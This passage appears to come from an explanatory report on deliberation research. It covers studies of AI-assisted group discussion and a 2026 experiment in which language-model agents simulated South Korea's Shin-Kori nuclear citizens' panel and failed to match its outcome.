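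Under Landemore and Mercier's theory, people who list arguments for their own side should become more certain. According to the paper, they instead became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. The effect was concentrated among people who had not been confident in their views and who rarely talked to the other party's supporters. After a month, it had lasted in some cases but not others. The positions were judgments about policy, and becoming more moderate does not necessarily make them better.

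*Beyond Moderation*, another Stanford working paper, describes an AI system that helps people talk to one another by writing consensus statements between rounds of discussion and suggesting what to discuss next. Participants preferred the resulting conversations and outcomes, but this does not show that their judgments changed.

Looking for common ground may also make a group's views more extreme. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had groups of four discuss Dutch climate policies with two kinds of AI. More members moved further in the direction their group already leaned when the AI summarized common ground than when it presented arguments from people whose views were missing from the group. Participants attributed this difference more to the new arguments than to comparing themselves less with other members. But there were only 16 participants, all students on one course,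 so the result is only a reason to run a larger experiment.

### A simulated nuclear poll

If a language model could predict how people would answer after deliberation, a company could learn what the public thinks about a new chatbot without recruiting anyone. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this against a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel members answered surveys before receiving information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session.

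The researchers created 498 simulated citizens, or agents, from records of the first survey. They told a language model each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and asked it to answer as that person. The agents then read short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six for three rounds. In a second version, which the researchers call a sealed monologue, each agent also spoke three times but saw only its own earlier statements.

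The table shows the share in favor of resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After materials | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
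| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

The real panel favored resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. On average, the simulated debates missed the panel's final result by 17.7 points and the monologues by 15.3. Assuming no change from the first survey's split would have missed it by only 2.2 points.

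The stable split hides a large change in the real panel. At first, 35.8 percent of its members were undecided, and by the end only 3.3 percent were. As shares of the whole panel, support for resuming therefore rose from

0.642 × 57.0 = 36.6 percent to 0.967 × 59.2 = 57.2 percent

and support for halting rose from 27.6 to 39.5 percent. Many people formed a judgment, and they divided in roughly the same proportions as those who already had one. When the researchers allowed agents to remain undecided, the share who did so at the start ranged from 11 to 67 percent, depending on the model.

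### Why the agents' debates are a poor guide

The debates and monologues ended within 9 points of each other in every model, so most of the change in the agents' positions did not depend on hearing other agents. This result doesn't show whether people need to hear from each other to change their views. In New Haven, briefing papers alone barely changed people's views on tax sharing.

Jang and colleagues also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. With no source given, 74.5 percent of the GPT-6-sol agents switched sides, compared with 18.1 percent when the argument was attributed to another participant and 92.6 percent when it was attributed to the agent's own previous turn. Attributing the argument to another participant reduced switching in all six models. If agents discount what other participants say, a simulation built from them omits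 much of the exchange a forum is meant to provide.

This does not show in the transcripts. When other language models rated the quality of debates on other Korean policy questions, groups in which no agent changed sides scored at least as high on justification, respect and responsiveness as groups in which many did.

The agents were also too similar to each other. The researchers had agents built from richer profiles answer an existing questionnaire on environmental policy. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people. A simulation like this will understate how much the public disagrees, so it cannot show whether deliberation would reduce the disagreement.

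Simulation may still be possible despite these failures. The simulated debates were much less substantial than the real panel's three days with experts and moderators, the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and Shin-Kori is only one poll. The models' knowledge of the real outcome does not explain the errors, because giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel. Anyone who wants to predict considered judgments this way would still first have to show that the method works on several real polls.

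Developers also train models on rules for how an AI should behave, so an agent asked to predict whether a citizen would say chatbots should disclose that they are AIs may repeat its developer's answer instead. Predicting preferences would be no easier. An agent might have to predict, for example, whether a lonely widower would come to want a companion chatbot after hearing from people who use one.

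Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments. Over three rounds, the average number of distinct reasons per GPT-6-sol agent rose from 2.3 to 4.1, and most agents gave reasons for both sides. Organizers could use a list of these reasons to check a briefing paper for gaps. They would still have to ask people which arguments matter to them, because the researchers had no record of real participants' arguments to compare with the agents'.
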